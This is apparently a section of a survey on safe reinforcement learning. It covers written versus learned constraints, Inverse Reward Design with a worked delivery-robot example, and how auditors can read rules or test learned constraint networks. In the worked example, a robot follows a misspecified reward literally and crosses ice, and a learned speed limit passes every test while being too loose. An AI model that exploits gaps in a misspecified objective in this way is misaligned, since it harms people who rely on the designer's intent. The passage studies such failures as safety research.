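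No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare written, learned and mixed constraints on the same task. Chua and colleagues compared written and learned constraints in a small grid. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) used both kinds on the same air hockey task in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but did not compare them directly. They aimed to improve ATACOM, which slows movements away from a limit as well as towards it. Restricting only movements towards the limit sped up learning with written constraints. With learned constraints, this helped when the agent controlled the arm's velocity but made no clear difference when the agent controlled acceleration.

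### A written objective as evidence of intent

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. They assume that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and probably chose a reward that leads to good behavior there. If w is the list of weights in the true reward, then

P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ),

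where φ counts the features of the behavior that the written reward produces in the training environment (such as steps on grass), and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards.

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot in a yard where a paved route takes 6 steps and a route across the lawn takes 4. She writes a reward of −1 per step and another −2 for each step on grass. The paved route earns −6 and the lawn −12, so the robot stays on the path. Later it works in a yard with ice, which she never considered. An icy route takes 5 steps, two of them on ice, and a clear route takes 9. The written reward is −5 for the icy route and −9 for the clear one, so a robot that takes the reward literally crosses the ice.

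With inverse reward design, the robot first works out what the written reward reveals. Take β = 1, and suppose that half of the rewards the designer could have written lead to the path and half to the lawn. If she really minds grass as much as she wrote, she would choose one that leads to the path with a probability of 99.8%. If she doesn't mind grass at all, the probability is only 12%. The written reward is therefore good evidence about grass. But neither route in the first yard had any ice, so the value of ice has no effect on these probabilities. If the robot began by considering three values for ice equally likely, it still does:

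| True extra value of each step on ice | Icy route | Clear route |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 15 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| −10 | −25 | −9 |

The icy route averages −5, so a robot that maximized the average would still cross the ice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case, so it takes the clear route. They concede that such a robot also avoids good surprises. If the first row were true, it would lose 24 points by being cautious.

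They tested the method in simulated grids where lava appeared only after the reward was fixed. Their agent avoided lava more often than an agent that took the reward literally, even when it received only raw measurements of each cell, with no label for lava. Avoiding lava was much harder when a classifier first sorted the cells into known terrain types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. No human designers took part in the tests. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), makes weaker assumptions about the form of the true reward.

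This approach can protect against a harm that nobody named if the agent can observe it and it looks different from what the designer tested. For example, it could prevent the agent from breaking a vase, but not if the agent's observations leave vases out.

Nobody seems to have published an extension to constraints, but the half-meter rule suggests how one might work. Suppose the designer tested the braking robot only at 1 m/s. "Stay 0.5 m away", "stay half a second away" and "stay half the square of your speed away" all require 0.5 m at that speed, so the tests could not distinguish them. At 2 m/s, they require 0.5, 1 and 2 m. A cautious robot would follow the strictest rule, braking twice as early as necessary but never hitting the wall. For this to work, the designer would have to record the test conditions along with the rule, and the candidate rules would have to include one that depends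 on speed.

The same reasoning applies to learned objectives. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a reward inferred from people's comparisons as another proxy for an unknown true reward. Similarly, a constraint learned from labels is good evidence only about the kinds of situations the labelers saw.

### Reading rules and testing networks

People can read a written rule and dispute it before the agent moves. For example, anyone who can do the arithmetic can object that a 20 m gap at 40 m/s is too short. Reading is not a reliable check, as Siu and colleagues' experiment showed, but it takes little effort and can't damage anything.

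A learned network has to be checked by testing, and tests can miss errors that someone reading a formula would see. In Yifru and Baheri's running task, the true speed limit was 3.21 and the learned one was 3.35, yet the learned formula classified every labeled run correctly. The two limits disagree only about runs with a top speed between them, and the data evidently contained none. A policy trained to run as fast as the learned limit allows is likely to reach a speed between the two. Anyone who knew the intended limit would have seen the error by reading the learned formula.

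An auditor can plot a network's output or search for the boundary between what it allows and what it forbids. Günster and colleagues plotted their learned constraint over half of the air hockey table and found that its predictions were poor in the corners. For the braking robot, an auditor could find the distance at which the network starts to forbid driving on at each speed, then compare that curve with the true stopping distance. This works because only speed and distance vary. Liu and colleagues' robot arm observes 33 numbers, and trying ten values of each would take 10³³ tests. Random sampling needs fewer tests, but finding no errors is evidence only about situations like those tested, and optimization may lead the agent into different ones.

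Mixed methods give people more to inspect. A user of Hazard World's agent could see from the mask that the interpreter had marked the grass instead of the water, although the mask covers only the cells in view. Harms that the constraints omit are harder to find. Someone who reads a short list of rules may notice that it never mentions vases, but a tester will discover the omission only by thinking to put a vase in the robot's way.
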